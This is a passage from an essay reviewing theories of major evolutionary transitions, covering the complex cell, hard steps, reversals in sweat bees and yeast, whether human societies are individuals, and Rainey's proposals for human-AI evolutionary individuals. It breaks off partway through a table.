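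Surviving lineages can be a misleading guide to how often a transition occurred. Suppose complex cells arose ten separate times and each lineage had a one-in-ten chance of lasting until today. If at least one lasted, the chance that exactly one did is 59%.

None of this is evidence that the complex cell did arise more than once. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a review of theories about the origin of mitochondria, notes that other lineages should have left some genetic signal and that researchers have found none. But a lineage that died out completely might leave no signal, so the lack of one is stronger evidence against surviving lineages than against extinct ones.

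### Was the complex cell special?

Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, doubt that the origin of the complex cell was as special as its reputation suggests. All living eukaryotes share a last common ancestor, but that ancestor probably lived alongside related lineages that had some or all of the same features. Booth and Doolittle suggest that the surviving lineage may have been "just lucky". They write that nobody knows whether its success was like winning at poker, which can take skill, or at roulette, which takes only luck.

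They also object to calling the event unique because its steps were jointly improbable. Every long evolutionary history is improbable in that sense, including the one that led to the red kangaroo. The parts of the process have parallels elsewhere. *Tremblaya*, the mealybug symbiont, has another bacterium inside it, so a bacterium can take in a partner without first becoming a complex cell. *Paulinella* imports proteins into its photosynthetic bodies, a step many biologists had considered almost impossible to repeat. A founding leafcutter ant queen carries a piece of fungus from her old nest to start the new colony's garden, and neither the ants nor the fungus can live without the other.

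The biochemist Nick Lane has argued that mitochondria were the decisive advantage because they gave cells far more energy per gene. Booth and Doolittle reply that *Trichomonas*, a single-celled parasite, has about 60,000 genes although its mitochondria no longer use oxygen to produce energy. They also compare a slime mould, a eukaryote with about 12,500 genes, with a bacterium that has about 7,500 and whose cells gather in much the same way. Without a microscope, it would be hard to tell which was structurally more complex.

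These examples weaken the claim that only a eukaryote could have become complex, but they don't explain why no bacterium has produced anything like a tree or a mammal. Booth and Doolittle accept that none has, and reply that what happened was not necessarily bound to happen. Their argument removes a reason to think the complex cell was miraculous, but it doesn't show that such a cell was probable. In 2026 the biologist Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo said it was increasingly accepted that complex cells emerged gradually from populations exchanging genes within microbial communities. This view doesn't show that complex cells were probable either, because a gradual process can still be rare.

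### The dispute over hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate these probabilities from timing. People appeared about 5 billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If observers usually evolved much faster than that, they should find themselves on a young planet. He concluded that observers would usually take far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that they appear only on the few planets where evolution happens to go unusually fast, often late in the star's stable life.

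Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", events that must happen before observers can evolve but that would take, on average, much longer than the lifetime of the star. With n equally hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On the planets that complete them, the last step comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step and five-sixths of the way for five. Carter proposed one or two steps. Later models of the Earth's climate suggested that plants will die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years, which would mean people arrived 70% to 80% of the way through the habitable period. Later writers proposed more steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the complex cell, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

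*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, a 2021 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, uses a statistical model to support Carter's argument. It contrasts the complex cell, which took over a billion years to appear, with many-celled life, which has arisen more than 40 times. The paper concludes that the expected waiting times for the transitions that led to people probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth.

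Mills and colleagues think the Earth's environment may have caused the delay. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and the air contained almost none for the first 52% of the planet's history. People need at least half of today's level, which has been reliably present for only about the last 9%. On this view, each step may have followed fairly readily once the environment allowed it. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they say their own doesn't make *Homo sapiens* inevitable. Their explanation also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, which they can support with models of the Earth's chemistry but can't check against a second planet. Telescopes may eventually help, since oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare on other worlds if the step to oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard.

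They also warn against using the major transitions as a list of hard steps. Only three of the five popular candidates for hard steps are major transitions, and many transitions, including those that produced the colonies of naked mole-rats and the Portuguese man o' war, had nothing to do with human origins. Phoenix's sequence from molecules to societies includes only the transitions that led to humans, but a similar list could end with naked mole-rats.

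### Transitions that went into reverse

Sweat bees have repeatedly given up eusocial colony life. In 2002 the entomologist Bryan Danforth mapped social behaviour onto the bees' family tree and inferred that eusociality had arisen three times and disappeared as many as 12 times. The numbers depend on the tree and on how likely one assumes gains and losses to be, but reversals have clearly been common.

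Some sweat bees can switch between social and solitary nesting within a generation. *Halictus rubicundus* forms colonies where summers are long enough to raise workers before the breeding brood, and nests alone where summers are too short. Jeremy Field and colleagues moved bees between northern and southern sites in the United Kingdom. They reported in 2010 that bees from solitary populations could produce social nests in the south, while bees from social populations nested alone in the north.

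Nobody has found a comparable return to solitary life in the lineages with lifelong workers. A few parasitic ant species have lost their workers, but they live in other ants' nests and rely on the workers there.

Some many-celled lineages have also returned to single-celled life. Most of today's single-celled cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) probably descend from many-celled ancestors, and at least one lineage lost its many-celled form and then regained it, according to *The many roads to and from multicellularity*. Brewer's yeast descends from fungi that grew as many-celled threads.

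Yeast has become the main laboratory organism for studying such changes. In experiments published in 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues grew single-celled yeast in shaken tubes, let the tubes stand briefly each day, and transferred only the fastest-sinking cells to fresh food. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this favoured mutants whose cells stayed attached after dividing. These mutants are called "snowflake" yeast because of their branching shape. A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* is enough to produce snowflake yeast, and *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that it can evolve in as little as seven days.

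Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018) then started with populations made up entirely of snowflake yeast and stopped selecting for fast sinking. After four days, nearly all the yeast was single-celled, and it stayed that way for the rest of the experiment (Evobites, *Beer, snowflakes, and the origins of life*, 2019). Reversal was faster in structured environments, where cells compete mainly with their neighbours, than in well-mixed ones. In a companion paper, *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolutionary reversals to unicellularity*, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano applied strong selection against clusters, and every replicate line returned to single cells. Adding some selection in favour of clusters hardly slowed the change.

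Some of these single-celled strains could still form groups. When researchers let them reproduce sexually by self-fertilisation, many-celled offspring reappeared, and the strains quickly formed clusters again once fast sinking was an advantage.

Other experiments show why both forms persist in nature. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, Jennifer Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues started with a wild strain that forms clumps and obtained single-celled descendants by repeatedly keeping the cells that had not sunk. The clumps survived freezing, alcohol and hydrogen peroxide better, but the single cells grew faster without these stresses.

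### Ratchets

If groups of cells form and dissolve so easily, some of them must have changed in ways that prevented a return to single cells. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) models how this could happen, starting from measured losses of fitness. Snowflake yeast was about 10% less fit than single cells when there was no advantage in sinking fast, and a bacterium that forms mats on the surface of liquids lost about 20% of its fitness when it had no need to live there. So when conditions stop favouring groups, selection for leaving them should be strong.

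In the model, conditions alternate between favouring grouped cells and favouring single ones. The population grows from 100 cells to 100,000, and then 100 cells chosen at random start the next round. Occasionally a cell gains a mutation that helps it in its current way of life. Libby and colleagues compare ordinary helpful mutations with ratcheting ones, which help a cell in a group but would harm it if it lived alone.

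Suppose that each kind of cell starts with a 10% disadvantage in the wrong conditions, and that three ratcheting mutations, each worth 0.03, spread among the grouped cells. The model's rules then give these fitnesses:

| Conditions | Grouped cells | Cells that leave the group |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring groups, at the start | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Favouring single cells, at the start | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Favouring groups, after three mutations | 1.09 | 0.81 |
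| Favouring single cells, after three mutations | 0.918 | 0.91 |

By the end, a cell that leaves the group does slightly worse than one that stays, even in conditions that used to favour leaving, mostly because cells have become worse at living alone. A grouped cell has gained only 0.018 in fitness in those conditions, and is still less fit there than its single-celled ancestor was. A transition can therefore persist even where the organisms would have done better without it.

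The ratchet takes time to work, and when Libby and colleagues raised the starting disadvantage from 10% to 50%, they saw no effect within the periods they simulated. But a large disadvantage favours another kind of ratchet, in which cells lose the ability to switch back. In simulations with steady conditions that favoured groups, the chance that a dividing cell would switch between the two forms fell from one in ten to about one in a thousand. Each kind of ratchet can also create conditions that favour the other.

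Gene loss in mitochondria and *Buchnera* also acts as a ratchet, and a much more complete one than any in the model. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, is a host that has lost its mitochondria entirely. But it is still a complex cell, so losing them did not return it to the state its ancestors were in before they had mitochondria.

The model includes only cells of two types, not separate groups or how they reproduce. Its result is therefore fairly general, since ratcheting could begin before a group is an individual. The model does not establish how common ratcheting mutations are, which only experiments can determine.

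### The long-running yeast experiment

Ratcliff's laboratory has run the Multicellularity Long-Term Evolution Experiment since 2018, selecting snowflake yeast for large size every day. Bozdag, who started the experiment, reports that it has passed 1,500 days and 7,500 generations.

The early clusters broke apart while still microscopic. Over 400 to 600 daily transfers, some populations evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. Their material went from weaker than gelatin to as strong and tough as wood. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, the clusters became larger and tougher by packing cells less densely, strengthening the bonds between mother and daughter cells, and growing branches that tangle together, so that a cluster breaks only if many bonds break at once.

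Snowflake yeast has a built-in single-cell bottleneck, because each piece that breaks off a cluster grew from one cell at its base. Nearly all the cells in each cluster are therefore clones.

Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, found that the yeast had doubled its two sets of chromosomes to four within the first 50 days. Laboratory yeast with four sets usually drifts back to two, but here the doubling lasted for the next 950 days in ten populations. The extra chromosomes made the cells larger and longer, which made the clusters bigger, and the experiment selected for bigger clusters every day.

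Group living persists here because it remains advantageous, which differs from a ratchet. Cell death is the better candidate for a ratchet. Snowflake yeast has repeatedly evolved a higher rate of cell death, probably because dying cells let large clusters split into smaller ones that grow faster. A single cell presumably gains nothing by dying, but Libby and colleagues note that nobody has yet confirmed such effects by competing otherwise identical cells with and without the trait, both in groups and alone. The experiment also depends on people selecting for size continuously for years. It shows how far group living can develop under steady selection, while the four-day reversals better indicate what happens when selection stops.

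### The lineages that stayed behind

Most lineages of bacteria and archaea have never become part of a larger individual, and most lineages of single-celled eukaryotes have stayed single-celled. They have not done badly. In the 2018 estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon:

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
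| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea | 7 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes, with some algae | 4 |
| Animals | 2 |
| Humans (part of the animal total) | 0.06 |

Bacteria outweigh all animals by 35 to one and people by more than a thousand to one. Plants outweigh bacteria, but much of their mass is wood, and nearly all of it comes from one lineage, the land plants. Dozens of other lineages also became multicellular, and most of them make up a tiny share of total biomass. Lineages that became multicellular have typically had far more modest results than oaks or whales would suggest.

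Groups that formed and soon dissolved left few fossils and often no descendants, so the transitions we can study are disproportionately the ones that lasted. This makes transitions look more successful and harder to reverse than they usually were, and it makes attempts look rarer. Sweat bees and yeast are useful partly because biologists can observe transitions in them before the short-lived groups have disappeared.

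### Is another transition due?

These counts give no basis for predicting when a transition will happen. If the 45 many-celled lineages that Lamża identified arose over about 1.6 billion years, one surviving lineage arose about every 36 million years among all eukaryotes. At a steady rate, the chance of another surviving lineage starting in the next hundred years would be about one in 360,000. Many-celled lineages certainly start more often than this, because most die out, but the ones that die out would be small clusters of cells that might be gone within a season. The origin of the complex cell is a single event, which is too few to estimate a usable rate.

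The competing accounts of how the complex cell arose do not support the forecast either. If its origin was a hard step, comparable unions are rare, and a long wait since the last one does not make the next more likely. If it arose once the environment allowed, forecasting a new union requires identifying the conditions it needs and showing that they now hold. Past transitions suggest some of those conditions, such as shared transmission and selection that favours the group for a long time, but we cannot infer them from the number of past transitions.

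Someone who expects a human-AI transition within decades can fairly reply that technology changes much faster than genes do. That forecast then depends on how people build, copy and come to rely on AI, and we can't use the history of cells and colonies to date it. A transition could also become hard to leave before it was complete. In the model by Libby and colleagues, a few changes that are useful inside a group and harmful outside it are enough to make leaving hard.

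## Have human societies already gone through such a transition?

In Phoenix's series, human societies come just before the merger of humans and AI. If human societies are individuals as bodies are, our ancestors went through a transition fairly recently, and another might look like a natural continuation. If they are not, the latest such transition in human ancestry was the origin of the multicellular body, about 600 million years ago.

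Even biologists who count human societies as a major transition have doubts. Szathmáry keeps them on his list because of language, but *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (Waring and Wood) quotes him as finding human groups "too transitory to allow for a major transition" in a purely biological sense. In 2023 he helped edit an issue of a Royal Society journal on the question. The editors' introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues), calls the field "still largely speculative".

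### A stalled transition, or one driven by culture

In 2007 the evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans had stalled partway through the transition from individual to group. Genetic selection among groups is strong only if the groups differ and compete. As Waring and Wood summarise his argument, migration mixes the genes of different groups, and trade makes groups depend on one another. People also become loyal to several groups at once, which weakens the pressure to cooperate within any one.

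Waring, an economist, and Wood, an ecologist, think culture can get round the obstacle. Newcomers to a group can adopt its language and customs, so groups can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix. Culture also changes faster than genes do. To compare the two, Waring and Wood use a standard equation from the study of breeding:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is how much a trait changes in a given time, h² is the share of its variation that is inherited, S is the strength of selection, and G is the length of a generation. For culture, G is the time between learning something and passing it on. Suppose h² and S are the same for genes and culture, a genetic generation lasts 20 years, and people pass on a new practice after one year. Culture would then change the trait 20 times as fast as genes would.

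Waring and Wood argue that culture often solves a problem before genes can respond. For example, caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died in childbirth, and a daughter born this way is more likely to need the operation herself. Such solutions usually require a group with hospitals and schools, so people's survival comes to depend more on the group and less on their own genes.

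Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. The first is culture's share of the variation in people's traits that culture and genes together explain. If culture explained 30% of the differences in a trait and genes explained 20%, the measure would be 0.6. The second is the share of the variation in people's fitness that comes from differences between groups. Both should rise from about 0 to about 1 during the transition. Waring and Wood judge that humans have entered the last of three stages but are "a long way from completing" it. They base this on examples, since nobody has measured either quantity for people as a whole.

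There is good evidence that culture often outpaces genes, but it mainly supports a change in how people inherit information, the first of the two 1995 criteria. It does not show that groups have become individuals. Waring and Wood also do not assume that the change is good for people. They point out that farming states spread across most of the world although the first farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which reports a later paper by the pair, Wood says that evolution "can create both good solutions and brutal outcomes".

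### Society as an emerging organism

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looks for a transition in the archaeological and historical record of the past 12,000 years. He uses three signs that he and a colleague had found in the origins of bodies and insect colonies: the number of parts, how specialised they are, and whether they can survive and reproduce apart from the whole. For human societies, he counts people and occupations:

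| When | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 years ago | Hunter-gatherer tribes | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| About 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, a farming town | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| 5,800 to 5,100 years ago | Uruk, a city-state | About 40,000 | More than 10 |
| 5,100 to 3,900 years ago | Egypt | 0.9 million, later more | More than 60 by the end |
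| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Today | Modern states | Over a billion in China | 5,412 on a US list |

A few members of a hunter-gatherer band could leave and start a new one, because most members had most of the skills they needed. Carmel thinks this became nearly impossible with the first city-states, since no small group of potters, clerks and weavers knew enough to found a society cut off from all others. He concludes that human society is at an early stage of a transition, like a primitive organism that soon falls apart.

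Carmel's figures follow only the largest society at each date and leave out the collapses. They therefore describe a maximum, which can rise without a general upward trend among societies, just as the maximum complexity of organisms can rise without a general trend toward complexity. Carmel also accepts that each of his three signs could appear without a transition. Being unable to leave is a form of dependence, which is half of West and colleagues' test, but he does not measure conflict, the other half.

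The order of events differs too. In bodies and insect colonies, the division between reproducers and helpers came first, in groups of hundreds, and other specialisation came much later. Human societies have thousands of occupations but no breeding caste. Carmel follows the biologist Eva Jablonka in replying that societies can evolve through changes in what their members do, so nobody has to give up having children. That may be true, but the human case still lacks one of the clearest features of the cases he compares it with.

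### Earlier dates and other units

Claes Andersson and colleagues place the transition much earlier, more than half a million years ago and possibly as long as two million years ago. In their "social protocell" hypothesis, they compare early human communities to the first cells. A primitive cell was a membrane around a mixture of molecules, and when it grew and split, each half kept some of the mixture. Customs and social ties similarly held together an early human community's set of traditions. If the community grew and split, both new communities would keep the traditions, and selection could begin to act on the whole set. Andersson and colleagues call the resulting unit a "sociont".

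Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, look in early human culture for each of the usual steps of a transition, from forming groups to inheriting group traits. They consider two kinds of part: early humans, and their traditions, which persist and spread somewhat as organisms survive and reproduce. Their main example is eating large animals, in the period from about 2.6 million years ago, when simple stone tools became common, to the spread of more refined handaxes, which first appeared about 1.7 million years ago. People had to find suitable stone, make tools, obtain a carcass and cut it up. Each task depended on the earlier ones, so Davison and Michod treat the traditions as an interdependent group. They conclude that human culture has gone through a transition, though they warn that they are not anthropologists and may have misjudged some of the steps.

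Supporters of a human transition disagree about what the new individual is and when it appeared. It could be a tribe with its way of life, a set of hunting skills or a modern state, and it could have appeared two million years ago or still be forming. Biologists also disagree about how cells came to form bodies, but they agree that the cells are the parts and the body is the whole.

### McShea's doubts

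McShea doubts that human societies belong on the same list as cells, bodies and insect colonies. He gives four reasons: people have too many ties outside any one group, societies seldom reproduce, specialisation is reversible, and there is little sign of a complexity drain.

McShea argues that a group must be a distinct thing before selection can turn it into an individual, which means its members must interact more with one another than with outsiders. Cells in a body meet this condition, but a person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members. Families spread across villages, and trade associations cross national borders. A transition also creates a hierarchy in which lower-level individuals are parts of higher-level ones. An army's chain of command is a different kind of hierarchy, because sergeants are not parts of captains.

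Modern life is not the only cause of this. Carmel reports that hunter-gatherers often moved between bands within a tribe. A whole tribe might be more distinct than a band, but showing this would require evidence of how often its members dealt with outsiders.

In the most integrated animal colonies, members take up one role early and keep it for life, often with a body suited to it. People train for years and may find it hard to change careers, but a firefighter can still become a pianist. Human reproduction is even less specialised. Almost any small random group of people would include some women and could found a new society, whereas a random group of fire ant workers could not found a colony. Carmel replies that even reversible specialisation is very different from a society in which everyone does everything. McShea accepts that flexible roles may work better than fixed ones, but argues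 that they don't fit the pattern of earlier transitions.

McShea calls his judgements "impressionistic" and describes the data that would test them. Researchers could map who interacts with whom in a society, and compare this with similar maps for cells in a body and for free-living cells. They could count how often societies split, grow and disappear, measure how permanent people's roles are, and compare the number of parts in people from different societies and in extinct human species. The results might show that societies have gone further towards individuality than he thinks, or have got there by a different route. He asks whether "major transition" would still be a useful name for both routes if they differ.

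### Have human brains shrunk?

If societies were becoming individuals, people might be losing parts, as cells did when they formed bodies. The most discussed candidate is brain tissue. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled 985 estimates of braincase volume for humans, their extinct relatives and fossil apes from the past 10 million years. Using a statistical method that finds when a trend changes, they found that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed somewhat about 1.5 million years ago. About 3,000 years ago, brains began to shrink, about 50 times as fast as they had grown.

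Smaller bodies could explain only a small part of the fall in brain size. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people needed less brain tissue once they could store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions as groups. They draw on ants, whose colonies can solve problems that no single ant could.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the same data and found no shrinkage. Only 23 of the skulls dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. More than half of all the skulls were in a single group dated to 100 years ago, which included 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers. That group averaged 1,297 ml, well below published averages for modern people of about 1,340 to 1,460 ml.

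Villmoare and Grabowski replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century so that the recent skulls would not dominate the result. They found no significant change in the trend over the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000. But averaging gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. In a reply, DeSilva and colleagues objected that the reanalysis had used only portions of their data. They maintained that brain size had fallen and dated the fall to between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago.

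Other researchers also think that brains have become smaller, though not necessarily 3,000 years ago. *Shrunken Social Brains* treats the fall as an established feature of the Neolithic, the period when farming began. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports an average of 1,499 ml for 29 skulls from the later part of the last Ice Age. That is roughly 40 to 160 ml more than the published modern averages, though 29 skulls are a small sample. The evidence for some shrinkage since the Ice Age is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden drop 3,000 years ago, but only a drop at the later date would suggest that complex societies were the cause.

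The comparison with ants is also uncertain. According to *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, evidence that workers in larger colonies have smaller brains is mixed, and in some groups of ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains.

Even a confirmed fall in brain volume would not establish a complexity drain, because a smaller brain can have all the same structures. McShea adds that a human being is physically able to survive alone in the wild, while as far as anyone knows none of our cells can. This is compatible with Carmel's claim that people can no longer leave society, because they lack knowledge that they could learn again, whereas a mitochondrion cannot recover its missing genes.

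### Do societies reproduce?

McShea's remaining doubt concerns how selection acts on societies. He distinguishes three ways in which one living thing can do better than another:

- Reproduction: it leaves more offspring that survive.
- Growth: it gets bigger, as when one aspen clone spreads over a hillside faster than its neighbours.
- Persistence: it lasts longer, as when a single-celled organism survives hard times in a protective cyst.

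Reproduction, growth and persistence can all change a population, but McShea credits reproduction with nearly all complex adaptations. Each offspring is a separate trial of a slightly different design, so a population of thousands tests thousands of variants at once. Something that only grows or persists must accumulate improvements one after another. McShea thinks most human societies leave no daughter societies, although some do split and European states founded many colonies. Those that succeed, in McShea's view, do so mainly by growing or persisting.

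Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, makes this the central objection to all the proposals. The theory of transitions explains how a collective acquires adaptations by showing how it comes to reproduce and compete with others of its kind, so the explanation fails without reproduction. A larger plant can produce more seeds, but a state that gains territory does not usually produce more states, so growth is a poor substitute for reproduction. Nejad Kourki allows that human history may include major transitions in the wider sense, but not transitions in individuality.

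This is a strong objection to treating modern states as individuals, but it relies on McShea's impression of how rarely societies reproduce, and nobody has checked that impression against a count. The objection is less decisive against the social protocell hypothesis, which describes communities that grow and divide. The difficulty for that hypothesis is deciding what counts as a community. Nejad Kourki points out that people and ideas moved freely between small bands, while larger groups with a shared language were too loosely organised to act as units.

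The critique also addresses Carmel's prediction that societies will control their members more tightly as the transition proceeds. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow have argued that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed without much control from above. If they are right, large societies need not take away their members' freedom. Nejad Kourki warns that people who believe losing freedom is natural may stop resisting it, and so help bring it about.

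Davison and Michod accept that human groups have no division between breeders and helpers, and they avoid part of the problem by assigning fitness to groups of traditions. Nejad Kourki replies that a tradition is a feature of people, more like a trait than an individual. This is less of a problem than it seems, because anyone who watches a toolmaker can learn a way of shaping a handaxe, change it slightly and teach it to others, whereas eye colour passes only from parents to children. Versions of a technique can therefore vary, multiply and die out, as Lewontin's conditions require.

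The harder question is whether a whole group of traditions reproduces as a unit. Genes on a chromosome do, because the cell copies them together. Hunting requires both toolmaking and tracking, but a young hunter could learn them from different people, or copy a neighbouring band's tools and nothing else. Sterelny has argued that people usually learn this way, combining several examples with their own practice, so that a cultural variant has no clear parent. Davison and Michod show that the traditions needed one another, but not that people inherited them as a package. Handaxes did spread across continents with *Homo erectus*, but people may simply have taken their skills with them when they moved.

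Even if archaeologists found packages of traditions that spread and died out as wholes, the parts of the new individual would be traditions. People would carry and perform those traditions, but they would not be parts of the individual in the way that cells are parts of a body. The finding would therefore not support the step from individuals to societies in Phoenix's series.

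## Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Even if human societies are not individuals, people might still join with AI directly, much as an archaeon once joined with a bacterium. Paul Rainey, who studies the evolution of bacteria, has made the fullest biological case for this. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he thinks people are very unlikely to form colonies like those of bees, but calls transitions that unite people with AI "imminently realizable". He made this case before the rapid rise of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and has revised it twice since, with Michael Hochberg in 2025 and alone in 2026. Carmel and colleagues describe this line of enquiry as more speculative than the other work on human transitions that they review.

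### What a human-AI pair would have to do

Rainey applies Lewontin's conditions to pairs of one person and one AI system. Each pair would be a Darwinian individual if pairs differed from one another, if they reproduced as pairs, and if new pairs resembled their parent pairs in traits that affect how many new pairs they produce.

People reproduce, and anyone can copy a program, but that is not enough to make humans and AI one evolutionary individual if each child starts with an AI unrelated to the one its parents used. The same problem applies to human gut microbes, which affect people's health but are picked up from many sources throughout life. Rainey points out that if babies received all their microbes from their mothers at birth and none afterwards, people and their microbes would evolve as single units, as insects and their inherited bacteria do.

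Rainey considers heredity the main difficulty in any egalitarian transition. The partners can each reproduce alone, so something has to make them reproduce together. Selection among pairs can't do this at first, because it requires pairs that already reproduce together. In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, he calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

### Reeds in a pond

Rainey's solution is scaffolding, in which outside conditions make collectives vary, reproduce and inherit before they can do so on their own. He illustrates it with a pond full of single-celled organisms that need oxygen. The cells use up the oxygen in the water, so they would grow best at the surface, but they need something to hold on to there, which reeds provide. One cell settles on each reed and divides until its descendants form a mat around the stem.

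The reeds stand far enough apart that the mats never merge, and mats that grew from different cells differ. Each mat eventually becomes too heavy and collapses. Cells from another mat can then drift over and start a new one on the empty reed. The mat those cells came from has in effect reproduced, and because its cells founded the new mat, the offspring resembles the parent. The spacing of the reeds and the movement of cells between them are enough to start selection among mats, even though the cells have no inborn ability to form a many-celled organism.

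The cells that divide fastest do best within a mat, but the mats that last longest have the most chances to colonise empty reeds. Over many rounds, cells that divide more slowly but make more of the glue that holds a mat together can therefore win. Rainey expects such mats to evolve their own life cycle, in which some cells build the mat and others disperse, and he notes that laboratory experiments have produced such life cycles. The mats would then depend less and less on the arrangement of the reeds.

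### Red and green bacteria

The mats contain cells of one kind, so they illustrate a fraternal transition. For unlike partners, Rainey reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differ only in a protein that makes one glow red and the other green. The researchers put an even mix into each of 60 small wells, where the colours combined to make yellow.

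After 48 hours, the researchers picked the 30 communities closest to an even mix and discarded the other 30. From each chosen community they took two samples of about 100 cells and used each to start a new community, bringing the total back to 60. They did this for 35 rounds. In a control, they picked the 30 communities at random.

Green cells grow faster than red ones, and by the end of the experiment they had taken over every control community. When the experimenters selected for an even mix of red and green, the communities stayed yellow.

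Suppose, for illustration, that green cells leave 20% more descendants than red cells in each round. An even mix would be about 55% green after one round and, if nothing opposed the trend, would have nearly 600 green cells for every red one after 35 rounds. But when 100 cells from an even mix start a new community, they rarely include exactly 50 of each colour, and the green share is typically about five percentage points too high or too low. Some communities therefore start with extra red cells and end the round close to even, and the experimenters choose those.

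The experiment shows that selection among collectives can overcome selection within them, even when the partners don't need each other, provided that someone arranges for the collectives to reproduce. It does not show that the partners come to depend on each other, though Rainey predicts that they would. Suppose that at first only one new community in ten closely resembles its parent, and then a mutant red cell appears whose interaction with green cells raises this to one in two. Communities with the mutant would soon replace the rest. Such interactions evolve in mathematical models, and the communities continue to resemble their parents after the selection stops. Nobody has yet shown this with the red and green bacteria. A collective may not outlast its scaffold, as with the snowflake yeast that went back to single cells within four days.

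The result is hard to apply to people. The experimenters chose which trait to select for, removed half of the communities every two days, and moved both partners together in a single drop of liquid, and nothing comparable happens to families. The experiment's 35 rounds of selection took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take more than 900 years.

### A copy for every child

Rainey then imagines a scaffold for people. A law requires everyone to have an AI device that learns from its user, and each child to receive a device with a copy of what a parent's device has learned. The devices differ because each has adapted to a different person. They influence their users' health, choice of partner and other things that affect how many children people have. Because of the copying, each child's device resembles a parent's. A person and their device together therefore meet all three conditions,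 without an implant or any change to human genes.

At first people could manage without the devices, which could not exist without them. Rainey expects selection to make people depend on the devices too, because pairs that work well together would produce more pairs, and he thinks the law would eventually become unnecessary. He suggests that copying from only one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria. If mitochondria came from both parents, the two sets could conflict and harm the child.

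Parents already give their children old phones with the family's apps and information on them. This is a loose kind of inheritance, since a child can delete the apps or ask for a different phone.

One could make the same argument about tools. Parents can hand down a good hammer, which might help their children support larger families. Rainey accepts that the two cases are strikingly similar. He replies that a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas AI learns and reacts in real time, so people and AI can adapt to each other much faster. This is a reason to expect human-AI pairs to change quickly once children inherit them, but not to expect that children will inherit them.

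### One AI for the whole world

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes a worldwide system, quite different from a personal device, that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The system would advise people, mediate between them and learn from them. Economic competition might favour systems that last and coordinate people well. This description comes from the article's opening pages, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in a blog post of the same title.

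Further passages, which C C (2025) posted on the science forum Scivillage under the same title, develop the comparison with the complex cell. AI would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would supply bodies, energy and reproduction. Rainey and Hochberg say the comparison fails in that the complex cell came from two lineages that each reproduced independently, whereas people made AI, which in this respect is more like farming or language.

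Natural selection also needs a population whose members differ, but under their proposal there would be only one human-AI composite if everyone belonged to one worldwide system. Bownds reads the article as suggesting that competition between cultures could turn into competition between combinations of culture and AI. That would provide several composites, but it would be doubtful whether they reproduce, as it is for human societies.

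The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg point to. AI influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour. They also rely on it for memory and decisions, so managing without it may become harder. These are all signs of heavy use or dependence. The influence on partner choice comes closest to the requirement because it affects who has children together, but couples who meet through an app do not pass the app on to their children.

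### Three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, starts from the point that AI comes from within human life. He calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage itself produces a new component and passes it on as part of a larger individual. Cancers that spread between animals, such as the one in dogs, show that a new Darwinian population can arise inside an existing organism. Rainey distinguishes three ways in which AI might become part of such an individual.

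| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human-AI composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that persists | No, but retraining and updates change it | No |
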